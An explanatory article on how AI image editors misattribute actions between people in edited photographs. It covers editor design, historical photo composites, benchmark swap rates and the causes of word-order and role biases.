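# Misattributed actions in AI-edited photographs of real people

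## What counts as a misattributed action in an edited photograph?

An AI image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction, such as "make the person sit down", and returns a new picture. Action misattribution occurs when the new picture shows a person doing something that another person did, that nobody did, or that the instruction gave to someone else. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for editors assigning actions by the order in which the instruction names people, regardless of who those people are in the picture. The figures in its tests are synthetic and anonymous. When the people are real and recognisable, the same fault produces a false statement about someone, in a format that most viewers treat as a record. Photographers and art departments made such pictures long before AI, and some of the clearest examples are old cut-and-paste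 jobs.

In linguistics, the agent is the one who performs an action and the patient is the one it is done to. In "Ana pushes Ben", Ana is the agent and Ben is the patient. Binding means attaching each action or attribute in the instruction to the right person in the picture. There is little to bind when the picture shows only one person, but with two, the editor has to work out which action or attribute belongs to whom. Given the instruction "make the man on the left in the blue shirt wave", the editor has to find the right man and then change his posture, and it can make the change perfectly but to the wrong man.

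### How an instruction-driven editor works

*Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the task as producing an edited image from a source image, also called the seed image, and a text instruction. Since 2022 the dominant editors have been diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in stages. The company Black Forest Labs published the design of one such editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, in a paper of the same name (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), with enough detail to follow an edit from start to finish.

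An autoencoder, a type of neural network, first compresses the seed image into a list of tokens, which are strings of numbers that each represent a small patch. It can also expand such a list back into pixels. The instruction is converted into tokens too. The editor then creates a third list, which starts as random noise, for the new picture. It appends the seed tokens to this list and gives the seed tokens a different position label to keep the two pictures separate.

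The network then removes the noise in steps. At each step it processes all three lists together and predicts how to shift the noisy tokens towards a finished picture. Only the output changes; the instruction and the seed image stay fixed throughout, as *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes for editors of this type. After the last step, a decoder turns the output tokens into pixels. Models of this kind typically need 50 to 250 passes through the network. Batifol and colleagues trained theirs to need fewer, and it produces a picture of about a megapixel in three to five seconds.

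The network learns to do this from millions of examples, each with a picture before the edit, an instruction and a picture after it. Training blends the "after" picture $x$ with noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network has to predict $\varepsilon - x$, the direction that leads from picture to noise. Following that direction backwards leads from noise to a picture.

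In this design, the editor draws every patch of the photograph afresh, using the original as a guide, including the faces that nobody asked it to change. (Some other editors use a mask to confine the change to one region.) The model learns to approximate $p(x \mid y, c)$, the probability of an output $x$ given the original photograph $y$ and an instruction $c$. That expression has no term for what happened in front of the camera. If the original leaves it unclear who pushed whom, the model can rely only on the instruction's wording and its training.

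Other editors are autoregressive. They produce the picture's tokens one at a time, basing each on the earlier tokens, the seed image and the instruction. Some editors combine the two designs, and for some of the best-known products, nobody outside the company knows which design is used. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, autoregression or both, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. The step-by-step account above is therefore reliable for open models like Kontext but a guess for ChatGPT. With either design, the inputs contain no information about the event unless the user or some outside source supplies it.

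### Four forms of the error

In a role reversal, the one acting and the one acted on swap places. Zhang and colleagues give the example of editing an image with the instruction "a teacher is pointing at a student", where the result can show the student pointing instead.

An edited photograph can also show the wrong person performing an action when there are two people and neither is acting on the other. One prompt in the same study describes a physician waving and a nurse saluting. If an editor starts from a picture of the two and returns a waving nurse and a saluting physician, both actions are present, but the wrong person is performing each one.

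Sometimes an edit adds an act, or an object in someone's hand, that was not taken from anyone else. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, describes a doctored photograph from 1950 that showed the US senator Millard Tydings in conversation with Earl Browder, a leader of the American Communist party. The forgers created the conversation by putting the two men side by side, and the picture may have contributed to Tydings losing his seat. AI enhancement, in which a generative model sharpens or completes a poor image by filling in plausible detail, can also add acts or objects, without any forger. The AI-enhanced images from Minneapolis are the best-known case.

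An edited photograph can also misattribute a real action by putting one person's face on the body of the person who performed it. The July 1992 cover of *Texas Monthly* showed Ann Richards, then governor of Texas, astride a Harley-Davidson. The magazine had spliced her head onto the body of a model who had sat on the motorcycle. Richards took it well, and Farid reports her reply that with such a nice body there was little to complain about. If the model had been photographed smashing a shop window instead, the same edit would have made Richards appear to commit a crime.

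These forms overlap. Swapping the two faces in a picture of a shove, for example, also reverses the roles. A viewer usually cannot tell how the software produced the reversal, and the person shown has no particular reason to care.

### Correct according to what?

There are two ways to judge an edited picture, and people who test editors and people who edit newspapers use different ones.

An edit is faithful to the instruction if the picture shows what the user requested. This is the standard in the research. Zhang and colleagues label an edit "correct" if the actions and roles match the prompt and "wrong" if they are swapped. For edits that change someone's posture or action, Zang and colleagues list the usual checks, which are whether the new pose fits the instruction and looks realistic, and whether the background and the person's identity are preserved. Anyone can run these checks with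 just the original picture, the edited one and the instruction. No other standard would make sense in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, because they generated the seed images, which don't show real events.

A picture is faithful to the event if it shows what happened. Photojournalists work to this standard. Joe Elbert, then the *Washington Post*'s assistant managing editor of photography, told Johnston (2003), in *Digital Deception*, "You never change reality". The standard is hard to apply because somebody has to know what happened, and pictures worth falsifying often show events in dispute.

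The two standards can easily give different results. Suppose Ana and Ben quarrel in a car park and Ana pushes Ben. A bystander's photograph, taken a second before the push, shows them face to face with their arms at their sides. Somebody then asks an editor to make the photograph show the push.

| Instruction | Edited picture | Matches the instruction? | Matches the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana pushes Ben" | Ana pushes Ben | Yes | Yes |
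| "Ana pushes Ben" | Ben pushes Ana | No | No |
| "Ben pushes Ana" | Ben pushes Ana | Yes | No |
| "Ben pushes Ana" | Ana pushes Ben | No | Yes |

If a user asks for a picture of Ana pushing Ben and the editing tool shows Ben pushing instead, the tool has made the error that benchmarks exist to count. But if the user asks for Ben pushing Ana when he never did, a benchmark would record the resulting picture as a success even though it defames Ben. The user may be lying, may have misremembered, or may have heard the story from Ana, and a tool that followed instructions perfectly would still produce the picture in each case.

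In the last case, the software happens to undo the user's falsehood by reversing the roles. This shows that a benchmark's error rate doesn't measure how often the pictures are false. Even the edit that passes both tests is less reliable than it looks. No camera recorded the push, so the position of Ana's hands and the look on Ben's face are made up by the model, and viewers would use those details to judge how hard the push was or whether Ben saw it coming.

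Many real instructions, such as "make this clearer" or "show one of them pushing the other", do not name an agent. The instruction standard then doesn't determine who should act, so the result can be judged right or wrong only against the event. Zhang and colleagues test similar prompts, such as "an animal is sleeping", on a picture of two animals, and they report that editors tend to give the action to the animal on the left. They score this as a bias because either animal would satisfy their standard, whereas in a photograph of Ana and Ben, one of the two answers is false.

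### Accidents and intentions

An edited picture can be false without anyone intending it to be. Tech Times UK's *I Don't Know Who That Person Is* (2026) reports that Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that an AI edit of a workplace photograph had smoothed away its visible signs. BBC Wales then tested several AI tools and found that they removed visible differences from other images too. The edit changed Morgan's appearance rather than what anyone was doing, but it shows how editing can alter a real person as a side effect, as one would expect from software that redraws faces.

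Accidents of this sort should become rarer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an editor that is newer than any Zhang and colleagues tested and keeps more of the original's details when the user changes the setting, style or composition. That should help in cases like Morgan's but not in cases like Ben's, because an editor that follows instructions better will more reliably produce the shove that Ben never gave.

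Some deliberate changes mislead viewers even though the editors did not intend to deceive. In 1994 *New York Newsday* joined two photographs so that the figure skaters Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan, bitter rivals at the time, seemed to be practising together. The caption called the picture a composite. Frank (2003) writes in *Altered Photos Break Public’s Trust in Media* that the editors approved it because the paper was not trying to fool anybody, but that its editor, Anthony Marro, realised when he saw the printed front page the next morning that people would be fooled anyway. The front page still showed the skaters doing something they had not done.

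### Who is identifiable?

A picture can misstate what a person did only if viewers connect it with that person. They usually do so by recognizing a face, but a caption alone can be enough, even when the face is clearly someone else's. In late 2026, images circulated that appeared to show Donald Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course, and posts named the woman as the president's assistant Natalie Harp. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, points out that anyone who compares the two women's faces will quickly see that they are different people, and that the images carry an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools. Only the posts connect the images with Harp and make them a claim about her.

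Clothing and place identify people less precisely. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their synthetic figures by details such as a police officer's uniform and badge or a physician's white coat. Such details show that an officer performed the action, but not which officer. Combined with a street, a date and a duty roster, they may be enough to identify the person. Identifiability therefore depends on who is looking. Colleagues and neighbours can recognise a jacket or a doorway that means nothing to a stranger, and their opinion may matter most to the person in the picture.

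### The soldier and the man with the child

A news photograph from Iraq is the best case for keeping the definition independent of AI. On 30 March 2003 Brian Walski, a staff photographer for the *Los Angeles Times*, took about 300 pictures near Basra of British troops under fire and civilians fleeing. He felt that none of them captured the day, so he combined two photographs of a British soldier in front of a crowd on his laptop, joining the left side of one to the right side of the other, as Johnston describes it. He sent the result to Los Angeles with 12 other images. It ran on the front page the next day, and the *Hartford Courant* printed it across six columns.

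According to AFP's *LA Times sacks photographer for manipulating war photo* (2003), the soldier in one original appears to be motioning civilians to keep down. In the other, he is no longer motioning, and a man carrying a baby is in the centre of the frame, looking towards the camera. A *Washington Post* description of the combined image, reproduced by the Bronx Documentary Center, has the soldier gesturing at the civilians while the man with the child seems to look at him "imploringly". If AFP's account of the originals is right, the edit made a look towards the camera seem like an appeal to the soldier. Frank says the two "appear to be interacting", and adds that such an encounter looks menacing even if the soldier means the child no harm.

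The composite was false only in how it related the figures, because it made the soldier's gesture appear to be aimed at the man with the child. The soldier really did direct civilians to take cover, the man really was there with a child, and the two exposures were taken only moments apart. Even the published caption, in which a soldier at the Azubayr Bridge "orders fleeing Basra residents to hit the dirt", fairly described the frame with the gesture. An editor who checked each figure and then the caption would have found nothing wrong. In the terms used above, this is an added act, but a mild one, since the composite did not reverse anyone's role or put a stranger's face on anyone. The caption also named nobody. It gave the soldier's nationality and the bridge and city where he was, from which most readers could not have identified him, though the rest of his unit might have known exactly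 who he was.

The Los Angeles Times dismissed Walski. Its *Editor's Note* says that he had combined the pictures "to improve the composition" and that the paper's policy forbids altering the content of news photographs. There is some doubt about how far he meant to deceive. A colleague, Don Bartletti, told the journalism institute Poynter (2003) that Walski had said he was "just messing around" and had not planned to send the image. Another photographer thought the work too intricate to be a mere lapse. Either way, he sent it without telling his editors it was a composite, and readers had no way of knowing.

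Several civilians in the background appeared twice, which revealed that the picture had been altered. Frank credits a reader with noticing the duplicates, but Johnston and Poynter both say it was a *Courant* employee, who in Poynter's account was looking through images for a friend. The editor who had chosen the picture for the *Courant*'s front page had missed them, and asked for an investigation after magnifying the picture to about 600 percent. Repeated figures are a by-product of pasting one photograph onto another, and an AI editing tool that generates the whole frame from noise need not leave any.

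## How often do image editors give the action to the wrong person?

In the most direct test so far, from March 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that image editors swapped the actions or roles of two synthetic figures in 4% to 38% of usable pictures. The rate depended on the editor and on the order in which the instruction named the figures. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for edited photographs of identifiable people. Other benchmarks come closer to real photographs because they use real people, larger groups or physical contact, but their scores can't be converted directly into a swap rate.

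### Two figures, two word orders

The benchmark, OTS-Bench, is named after "Order-to-Space Bias", the tendency of image models to position people and assign their actions according to the order in which they appear in the prompt. In 2,200 of its 4,300 test cases the model edits a seed image, and in the rest it makes a picture from text alone.

In half of the editing cases (1,100), the instruction clearly assigns the actions. The seed image shows two well-separated subjects, one on the left and one on the right, and each case has two versions of the instruction. If a physician is on the left and a nurse is on the right, the Aligned version names them from left to right, as in "the physician is waving and the nurse is saluting", and the Reverse version is "the nurse is saluting and the physician is waving". Both describe the same picture, so an editor that matches actions to people correctly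 should do equally well on both, and any gap between the two scores is an effect of word order. In other cases, one subject acts on the other, for example by pointing at them or patting them on the shoulder.

A vision-language judge, which is a model that looks at an image and answers questions about it, then labels each result correct, wrong (meaning swapped) or invalid. A result is invalid if the judge cannot tell, for instance because a figure has become unrecognisable, an extra person has appeared, or both figures are doing what only one should. The score is

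$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}}},$$

which leaves the invalid results out altogether. Since every wrong result is a swap, the swap rate is simply 100% minus the accuracy. This also means that an editor assigning actions at random would score about 50%, so 50% is the baseline to keep in mind when reading the table.

| Editor | Accuracy, Aligned | Accuracy, Reverse | Swap rate, Aligned | Swap rate, Reverse |
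|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 1 (Google) | 96.3% | 91.9% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| GPT-Image (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 79.6% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 88.1% | 78.8% | 11.9% | 21.2% |
| Midjourney v7 | 87.3% | 82.1% | 12.7% | 17.9% |
| FLUX-dev | 84.3% | 76.8% | 15.7% | 23.2% |
| Kling-v2 | 81.3% | 75.6% | 18.7% | 24.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.5% | 71.8% | 20.5% | 28.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 73.5% | 62.2% | 26.5% | 37.8% |

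All eight editors did worse when the instruction named the right-hand figure first. GPT-Image had the largest gap, with its swap rate rising from 5.6% to 20.4%. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, because sampling error on a rate of about 20% would be between two and three percentage points either way if nearly all 1,100 results were valid. Stable Diffusion XL, the weakest of the eight, scored closer to 50% than to 100% on the Reverse cases, where random guessing would score 50%.

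People rarely check whether their instructions name everyone from left to right. If half of those instructions named people from right to left, these figures would average about 13% of usable pictures for GPT-Image and 6% for Nano Banana 1.

Word order can't explain the swaps in the Aligned column, because there it matched the layout. Even the best editor in the test sometimes gave the actions to the wrong figures under these favourable conditions.

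### When the instruction names nobody

In the other 1,100 editing cases, the instruction does not specify which subject should act, as with the sleeping animal mentioned earlier or "the person is raising one hand" for a picture of two people. In these cases, the judge keeps only the results in which exactly one subject performs the action and records which side that subject is on.

From this Zhang and colleagues calculate what they call a homogenization score. If $p$ is the percentage of valid results in which the left-hand subject acts, the score is

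$$|2p - 100|.$$

An editor that picks each side half the time scores 0, and one that always picks the same side scores 100. The percentage of edits going to the favoured side is therefore (100 + score) / 2. For Qwen-Image, which scored 83.4, that is about 92%. The score doesn't show which side was favoured, but it was probably the left, since the editors generally picked that side more often.

| Editor | Homogenization score | Share of edits going to the favoured side |
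|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 83.4 | 92% |
| Kling-v2 | 82.6 | 91% |
| Midjourney v7 | 63.2 | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 55.8 | 78% |
| Nano Banana 1 | 51.8 | 76% |
| FLUX-dev | 42.6 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38.4 | 69% |
| GPT-Image | 35.4 | 68% |

For photographs of real events, a high homogenization score does not mean a high error rate. Suppose an editor is given the photograph of Ana and Ben face to face in the car park and told to "show one of them pushing the other". If the person who really did the pushing is equally likely to be on either side, an editor that always picks the person on the left is wrong half the time, and so is one that picks at random and has a perfect homogenization score of 0. The bias affects who gets blamed, usually the person on the left, but not how often the blame is misplaced.

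### How good is the judge?

A model labelled the pictures and nobody checked them all by eye, so the swap rates are only as accurate as the model's labels. To choose the model, Zhang and colleagues had expert annotators label 2,400 pictures, 400 for each of six measures covering both editing and generation from text, and compared four candidate models' labels with theirs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored highest at 0.81, which here corresponds to matching the human label on about 90% of the pictures. The others scored 0.72, 0.62 and 0.47.

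The choice of judge made a large difference to the measured swap rates. In the edited pictures from this sample, the human annotators found swaps in 10.2% of valid Aligned results and 17.5% of valid Reverse ones. The chosen judge's rates were slightly too low, at 9.6% and 16.3%. The rates from the worst candidate, llava-critic-r1-7b, were 3.1% and 4.8%. Anyone who had used that judge would have concluded that swaps were rare and that word order hardly mattered.

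Even the chosen judge makes enough mistakes to leave the lowest rates uncertain. It and the annotators gave opposite labels to 86 (4.2%) of the 2,032 pictures that both considered valid. That figure pools all six measures, so it is only a rough guide to editing, but it is close to Nano Banana 1's Aligned swap rate of 3.7%. Judging errors could account for much of that 3.7%, or the judge could have missed a few swaps. The Reverse rates of 20% and above are much more reliable.

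For the unclear instructions, if both figures show signs of the action, the judge's prompt has a rule for crediting the left-hand figure when it shows them more prominently, but no matching rule for the right-hand one. This lopsided rule doesn't seem to have done much harm. It would be expected to exaggerate the preference for the left, but on the human-labelled sample the judge's homogenization score was 63.9, lower than the annotators' 68.7.

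### From synthetic figures to photographs of people

The invalid results are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how often an edit misrepresents a person. Annotators marked 239 of the 2,400 sampled pictures (about 10%) invalid, but OTS-Bench doesn't report the number for each editor. An editor isn't penalized for garbling difficult cases, because the score excludes invalid pictures. Some of those pictures contain action misattributions. If the instruction has only the nurse saluting and the result shows the physician saluting too, OTS-Bench excludes the picture, even though it shows the physician doing something nobody asked for.

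Of the 1,100 pairs in the cases with clear instructions, 500 are people, 300 are animals and 300 are objects, such as a cracked monitor next to an intact phone. Each editor gets a single score for all of them, so there is no separate swap rate for people. There is also no separate rate for true role reversals, because the score combines cases where one subject acts on another with cases where each acts alone.

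The people's work clothes also make them easy to tell apart. Two men in dark jackets would probably be harder, and blurred figures in a phone picture harder still. However, a real user can look at the result and try again. OTS-Bench is a good test of whether editors swap roles and whether word order makes the problem worse, but its percentages don't measure the chance that an edited news photograph shows the wrong person performing the action.

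### More people in the picture

*MIBE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July, tests scenes with two subjects, which is the easy case, and with four, six and eight. The task differs slightly from editing a single photograph because the model receives a separate reference picture of each subject and has to combine the subjects in a new scene, following a prompt such as "elderly black woman lifts the travel suitcase". The 80 reference subjects are again synthetic, and only 30 of them are people. The scenes range from no contact, to one subject partly hiding another, to physical contact such as holding or hugging.

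Two of the researchers judged each picture independently, without knowing which model had made it. They checked whether every subject was present, whether each one looked like its reference, and whether the actions and positions matched the prompt. Only 28.1% of the pictures from the best model, GPT-Image-1.5, passed all three checks with both researchers. The figure was 23.2% for Seedream 4.5, 19.0% for Nano Banana, and below 5% for each of the other three models.

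These pass rates are much lower than those on OTS-Bench, mainly because the standard here is much stricter. A picture fails on interaction if a burger floats in mid-air or a loaf of bread is absurdly large, and one flaw anywhere fails the whole picture. The rates also depend on how the two annotators' judgments are combined. GPT-Image-1.5 rises from 28.1% to 61.2% if only one annotator has to approve each point. The annotators agreed closely on whether everyone was present (kappa 0.85) but only moderately on interaction (0.47), the category that includes actions given to the wrong person. Even so, interaction was the weakest of the three points for both GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5.

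The annotators consistently found that pictures got worse as the number of subjects grew. People went missing, faces and clothes matched the references less closely, and models confused or merged people who looked alike. Chen and colleagues describe this trend without giving a failure rate for each group size. Some decline is inevitable because a two-subject prompt contains one relation and an eight-subject prompt contains four. A model that got each relation right 90% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 66% of the time. Lookalikes also become more common. Two people of the same ethnicity appear together in 7% of the two-subject scenes used to train the benchmark's automatic scorer, and in 69% of the eight-subject ones. Real group photographs have the same problem, especially when everyone is in uniform.

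Some of the failures would be serious in a picture of real people. In one six-person scene, Seedream left out a man in a black suit and put his tie and formal shirt on a man who should have been wearing a bomber jacket. Anyone who identified people by their clothes would misidentify him. When Nano Banana had to show one person doing two things, it once drew two similar-looking people doing one each, which would mislead anyone counting the participants. Elsewhere it dropped one of the actions.

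Chen and colleagues also tried real photographs as references for 22 new subjects. The share of Nano Banana's pictures that passed the appearance check fell from 47.2% with synthetic references to 30.6% with real ones, while the share that included every subject hardly changed. The sample is small and only 10 of the subjects are human, but the result suggests that tests on synthetic figures overstate the models' performance, at least on likeness.

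The automatic scorer, MIE, has some of the same weaknesses as OTS-Bench's judge. It picked the same winner as the annotators in 92.2% of the pairs on which the annotators agreed, but high agreement was easy to reach because in most match-ups one of the two models won nearly every time. In the 139 pairs where the usual loser won, MIE picked it in only 62.

### The right pose with the wrong face

An edit can also keep the action but change who appears to perform it. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MultiBind* with 508 real photographs, each showing two to four people, 1,527 in total. They turned each person into a separate reference picture with a standardised pose and expression, filled in the background where the people had been, and wrote a long description of the scene. The researchers then had six models rebuild each photograph from these pieces, and compared every rebuilt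 person with everyone in the original to see whose face and whose pose the model had used.

| Model | People whose face moved towards someone else's | Pictures with swapped faces | People whose pose moved towards someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15.6% | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 30.7% | 18.2% | 7.9% |
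| Seedream 4.5 | 36.1% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 36.2% | 17.1% | 5.5% |

Pose is the closest measure of action here, and poses were mixed up between people much less often than faces. The prompts may have helped, since they averaged 474 words and labelled everyone as Subject A, B or C, far more guidance than an ordinary user gives. But even with Nano Banana Pro, about 31% of people ended up in a pose that matched neither their own in the original nor anyone else's, so the edited image may show them doing something they never did.

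In the face figures, a face counts as having moved towards someone else's when a face-recognition model rates its similarity to that person's face above a threshold, which Tian and colleagues set using human judgments. With the better models, the usual result was a blend of two people's features, and a viewer might recognise either of them or neither. About 2% of the pictures from GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro had a clean swap, with each person's face on another's body. That is the closest available estimate of how often a good editor puts a real person's face on someone else's action. It comes from rebuilding group photographs, so it may not carry over to simpler edits.

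### People touching each other

Shoves, punches and embraces all involve contact, which OTS-Bench barely covers. *MPIE-Bench* (Lin, Du and colleagues, July 2026) has 2,500 examples taken from videos of real people. In each example, the reference pictures are frames where the people stand apart, and a frame from the same video where they interact shows how the result should look. A vision-language model wrote the instruction for getting from one to the other, and human reviewers checked it. The examples range from conversation to hugging, carrying and grappling, and 399 of them involve three or more people. The benchmark was used to test ten editors, including the more recent GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3 Pro Image (also known as Nano Banana Pro) and Seedream 5 Pro.

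The instruction-following score comes closest to measuring action misattribution. For every example, a model wrote a set of questions from the text of the instruction alone. These include whether the man is resting his cheek against the woman's, rather than the other way round, and whether she is holding a yellow plaid gift box. A vision-language model then answered each question with yes, partial or no for each edited picture. The three newer commercial editors each scored 0.93 out of 1, while the seven open ones ranged from 0.54 for ACE++ to 0.86 for FireRed-Image-Edit.

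A score of 0.93 does not mean a swap rate of 7%, because only half of the score comes from questions about who does what to whom. Questions about each person's own role make up 35%, and questions about props 15%. A score of 0.93 could therefore mean no failures on the who-does-what-to-whom questions, or the equivalent of about one in seven. A failed question also isn't necessarily a swap, since the action may be missing altogether, for example if nobody's cheek is resting on anyone else's.

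Contact also causes bodies to merge. Lin and colleagues fitted three-dimensional body models to the people in each picture and scored whether the models accounted for every visible limb, and whether the bodies touched in the way the instruction required. No editor scored above 0.65 for limbs or 0.72 for contact. In a photograph of a shove, the arms show who pushed whom, so a fused or extra arm leaves viewers to decide for themselves. The limb scores of Gemini 3 Pro Image, Seedream 5 Pro and FireRed-Image-Edit fell from the second-highest level of contact to the highest, while those of several open editors hardly changed. The benchmark doesn't give separate instruction scores for each level of contact, so it can't show whether touching makes swapped roles more likely.

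A vision-language judge with a general checklist missed most of this. It gave the three commercial editors 0.98 or 0.99 for interaction on pictures with plainly fused limbs. When five people rated 170 difficult pictures, the judge's answers on two of the ten checklist items barely correlated with theirs (0.09 and 0.17). This comparison didn't cover the separate questions used for the instruction scores, so it is unknown how well the 0.93 would match human ratings.

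The same judge was much better at counting people, and by its count, the three commercial editors showed the wrong number in 26% to 29% of their pictures. OTS-Bench would have discarded such pictures as invalid.

### The editors people use now

Newer versions have since replaced most of the products in the OTS-Bench table. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), whose results date from October, lists GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5 Flare alongside GPT-Image-1, and Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 alongside the original Nano Banana. Qwen-Image has reached version 3.0. Nobody seems to have published OTS-Bench scores for the newer versions.

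The limited evidence suggests that editors have improved. In August, *MIEScore* (2026) compared editors on combining several source images, and GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro followed instructions best overall. GPT-Image-2 did particularly well on edits involving interaction. Neither result is a swap rate, but together with the 0.93 on MPIE-Bench, they make it unlikely that the leading editors now do worse than Nano Banana 1 did on simple two-figure scenes. How much better they do is unknown. The GPT-Image results are a reason for caution, because the editor looked excellent with one word order but got a fifth of the scorable cases wrong with the other.

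Keeping people recognisable is still a problem for the newest models. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, tested GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5 Pro, among others, using profiles of about 300 people. Likenesses were worse when the picture showed several people, a face was small, the original was badly degraded, or the user made repeated edits. Ren, Zhang and Xia work for Phota Labs, which sells a product meant to fix this problem. That product did well in the comparison, so their ranking deserves some suspicion. But the conditions they list are common in bystanders' photographs of a disputed event, which usually show several people, often with small, blurred faces.

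## Why do editors swap roles or invent them?

Image editors misattribute actions for at least four reasons. They use the order of names in an instruction to decide who stands where, default to what people of a certain kind usually do, mix up the features of people in the same picture, and fill in details that a poor photograph didn't record. Several of these problems can affect the same edit. Most of the experiments on name order and expectations used pictures generated from text alone, with no real people, so applying their results to edited photographs requires an extra inference. The evidence on mixed-up faces and sharpening is more directly relevant because some of it starts from real photographs.

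### The order of the names

Image models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, most of them from the web. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the order of things in a caption is linked to their positions in the picture, using two public collections, LAION-2B-en-aesthetic and DataComp-Large. A program discarded spam and captions of abnormal length, then searched the rest for those that joined two things with "and" or a word such as "near" or "beside", as in "a cat and a dog". The vision-language model that also judged OTS-Bench then kept only the pictures that showed both things side by side and clearly separated, and identified the one on the left.

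The thing named first was on the left in 89.2% of the 23,020 remaining pairs from LAION and 87.2% of the 10,150 from DataComp. If caption writers ignored the layout, both figures would be about 50%. The most likely reason is that people who write English also describe pictures from left to right, but this is a guess that could be tested by comparing captions in Arabic or Hebrew.

A model trained on such captions will usually be right to put the first-named figure on the left. FLUX-dev does so in about 94% of usable pictures generated from text alone. In an edit, however, the seed image has already fixed who stands where. Suppose a physician is on the left, a nurse is on the right, and the instruction is "the nurse is saluting and the physician is waving". The learned habit links the salute, which is mentioned first, with the left side of the picture, so the physician salutes instead of the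 nurse.

That account fits the higher swap rates when the instruction names the right-hand figure first, but the caption counts alone don't prove it, because they cover things standing next to each other, not one person doing something to another. LAION and DataComp are also substitutes for the editors' actual training data, which companies such as Google and OpenAI don't publish.

Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 captioned pictures and added a mirror image of each under the same caption, so that each caption went with both layouts. They then trained FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image a little more on these pictures. This weakened the preference for one side. When the instruction didn't specify who should act, Qwen-Image gave the action to the person on its favoured side in 66% of edits, down from 92%. But when the instruction was clear, the accuracy gap between the two word orders did not shrink. It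 stayed at 7.5 percentage points for FLUX-dev and rose from 9.3 to 10.4 for Qwen-Image. So the captions seem to cause the left-right default, but either the swaps in clearly worded edits have some further cause or 2,000 pictures were too few to remove them.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested when the order of names takes effect. They picked 500 pictures that FLUX-dev had generated from text, all of which followed the order of names in the prompt. They generated each one again with everything else unchanged, but reversed the names partway through, for instance from "a man and a woman" to "a woman and a man". If the layout was not yet fixed at that point, the finished picture should follow the new order.

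| Step at which the names changed places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures following the new order (A first, then B first) | 25.0% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Pictures following the new order (B first, then A first) | 23.0% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Even at step 1, three quarters of the pictures kept the old layout, and by step 5 nearly all of them did. This is expected of diffusion models, which set the large shapes early and add texture and detail later. If the early steps put the wrong person in the wrong place, the later steps will refine details such as that person's hands and expression rather than correct the mistake.

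However, the experiment was limited to one model and to pictures that already showed the bias, and it measured where figures stood rather than what they did. In an edit, the positions are known from the start, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent test of when an editor determines who performs the action.

Word order is only part of the cause, since every editor in OTS-Bench made some swaps even when the instruction named the figures from left to right.

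### Who usually does what

An image model asked for a mouse chasing a cat will often produce a cat chasing a mouse. *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) calls this role collapse and introduces a benchmark, RoleBench, to measure it. RoleBench covers ten actions, including chasing, feeding, carrying and kissing, each with a familiar scene and the same scene with the roles reversed. Some of the reversed scenes involve only people, such as a boy feeding a woman or a scientist carrying a fireman. The basic prompts for both versions name the agent first, so the order of mention can't explain why models do well on the familiar scenes and badly on the reversed ones.

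To score a picture, a vision-language model rates from 0 to 100 how well it matches a sentence. Malakouti and Kovashka did this once with the sentence they had asked for and once with the roles reversed, and took the difference:

$$\beta = \text{score(reversed sentence)} - \text{score(requested sentence)}.$$

A positive $\beta$ means the picture looks more like the opposite of the request. For the familiar scenes, all five models tested had strongly negative values, between −23.6 and −33.6. For the reversed scenes, all five had positive values, from 10.1 for AuraFlow2 to 23.1 for Stable Diffusion XL, with DALL-E 3 at 16.0.

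These numbers aren't swap rates, and they may exaggerate the problem. The scoring model also learned from captioned pictures, so it might rate "cat chasing mouse" a little higher whatever the picture shows. Only a large preference of that kind could produce the whole effect, but a smaller one could account for some of the 23.1.

Malakouti and Kovashka found that models that fail to draw a mouse chasing a cat can draw a mouse chasing a boy. Pictures of both scenes are rare, so rarity alone doesn't explain the failure. They attribute it to the fact that pictures of a cat chasing a mouse are very common, while pictures of a boy chasing a mouse aren't. They inferred this from how the models behave and didn't count either mouse-chasing scene in the training data.

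The researchers tested this idea with a training method called ReBind. A language model breaks a difficult scene, such as a mouse chasing a cat, into two easier ones. One keeps the unusual agent ("mouse chasing boy") and the other keeps the unusual patient ("girl chasing cat"). DALL-E 3 draws both, a filter removes pictures with the roles the wrong way round, and Stable Diffusion XL is trained further on the rest. None of these extra training pictures shows a mouse chasing a cat. The model's bias on the reversed scenes still fell from 23.1 to 7.9, and people preferred its pictures to the original model's in 69% of side-by-side comparisons.

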